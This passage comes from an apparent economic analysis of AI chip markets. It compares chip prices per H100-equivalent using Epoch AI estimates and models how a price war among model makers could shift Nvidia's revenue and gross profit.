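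Thin margins pose a more serious threat to Nvidia by giving model makers a stronger reason to look for cheaper chips. Suppose the chip time for a batch of tokens costs $1, and a cheaper chip would cut that by 30 percent, the low end of what Amazon claimed for its chips against the H100 in 2024. If the batch sells for $4, switching raises the model maker's gross profit from $3 to $3.30, or by 10 percent. If competition has pushed the price down to $1.25, switching more than doubles gross profit, from $0.25 to $0.55.

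The figures below show how large the saving might be. They come from Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices and computing power, except those for the GB300, which are calculated from Epoch AI's data on performance per dollar.

| Chip | Designer | Price for the computing power of one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | $25,000 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | about $10,700 |
| MI300X | AMD | about $9,500 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | about $5,900 |
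| TPU v6e | Google | about $4,400 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about $25,900 |

The differences overstate what an inference provider would save. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the price of a custom chip such as the TPU is what its designer pays suppliers like Broadcom, which leaves out the margin Google or Amazon adds when it rents out the chip. The comparison also uses the chips' theoretical maximum speed, while the cost of a token depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Nvidia says Blackwell has cut some inference providers' cost per token by up to 90 percent compared with its earlier chips. If that is right, a provider under pressure to cut costs might buy newer Nvidia chips instead of a competitor's.

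Switching also takes time because programmers are used to writing software for Nvidia's chips, and during a shortage there are few other chips to switch to. But Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, so large model makers have an option they didn't have two years ago.

### More computing, more revenue and more profit

Computing power sold, a chip maker's revenue and its profit can grow by very different amounts. Suppose the industry sells chips with the computing power of 10 million H100s in a year. Nvidia supplies 70 percent of that computing power and charges $10,000 per H100-equivalent, which costs it $2,500 to make. A price war among model makers then increases demand.

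If chip makers can expand, total computing might rise by 30 percent. Suppose model makers also buy more from Nvidia's competitors, which reduces Nvidia's share to 60 percent, and Nvidia cuts its price by a tenth to keep customers. If chip makers can't expand, total computing and Nvidia's share stay the same, and Nvidia might raise its price by a fifth.

| | Before the price war | Chip makers expand | Chip makers can't expand |
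|---|---|---|---|
| Computing sold, in millions of H100s | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Nvidia's share | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Nvidia's sales, in millions of H100s | 7 | 7.8 | 7 |
| Nvidia's price per H100-equivalent | $10,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| Nvidia's revenue | $70 billion | $70.2 billion | $84 billion |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $52.5 billion | $50.7 billion | $66.5 billion |

When chip makers expand, Nvidia sells 11 percent more computing power, but its revenue hardly changes and its gross profit falls by 3 percent. Its competitors' sales rise by 73 percent, from 3 million to 5.2 million. When chip makers can't expand, Nvidia's gross profit rises by 27 percent even though AI use doesn't increase.

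In late 2026, supply is growing fast, but rents show that demand has grown faster. For now, a price war among model makers would therefore probably raise the price of computing more than the amount sold, and Nvidia would share that gain with cloud companies, memory makers and lenders. As supply catches up, more of the benefit would go to AI users, and Nvidia's share would depend on how many of the additional chips it sold.
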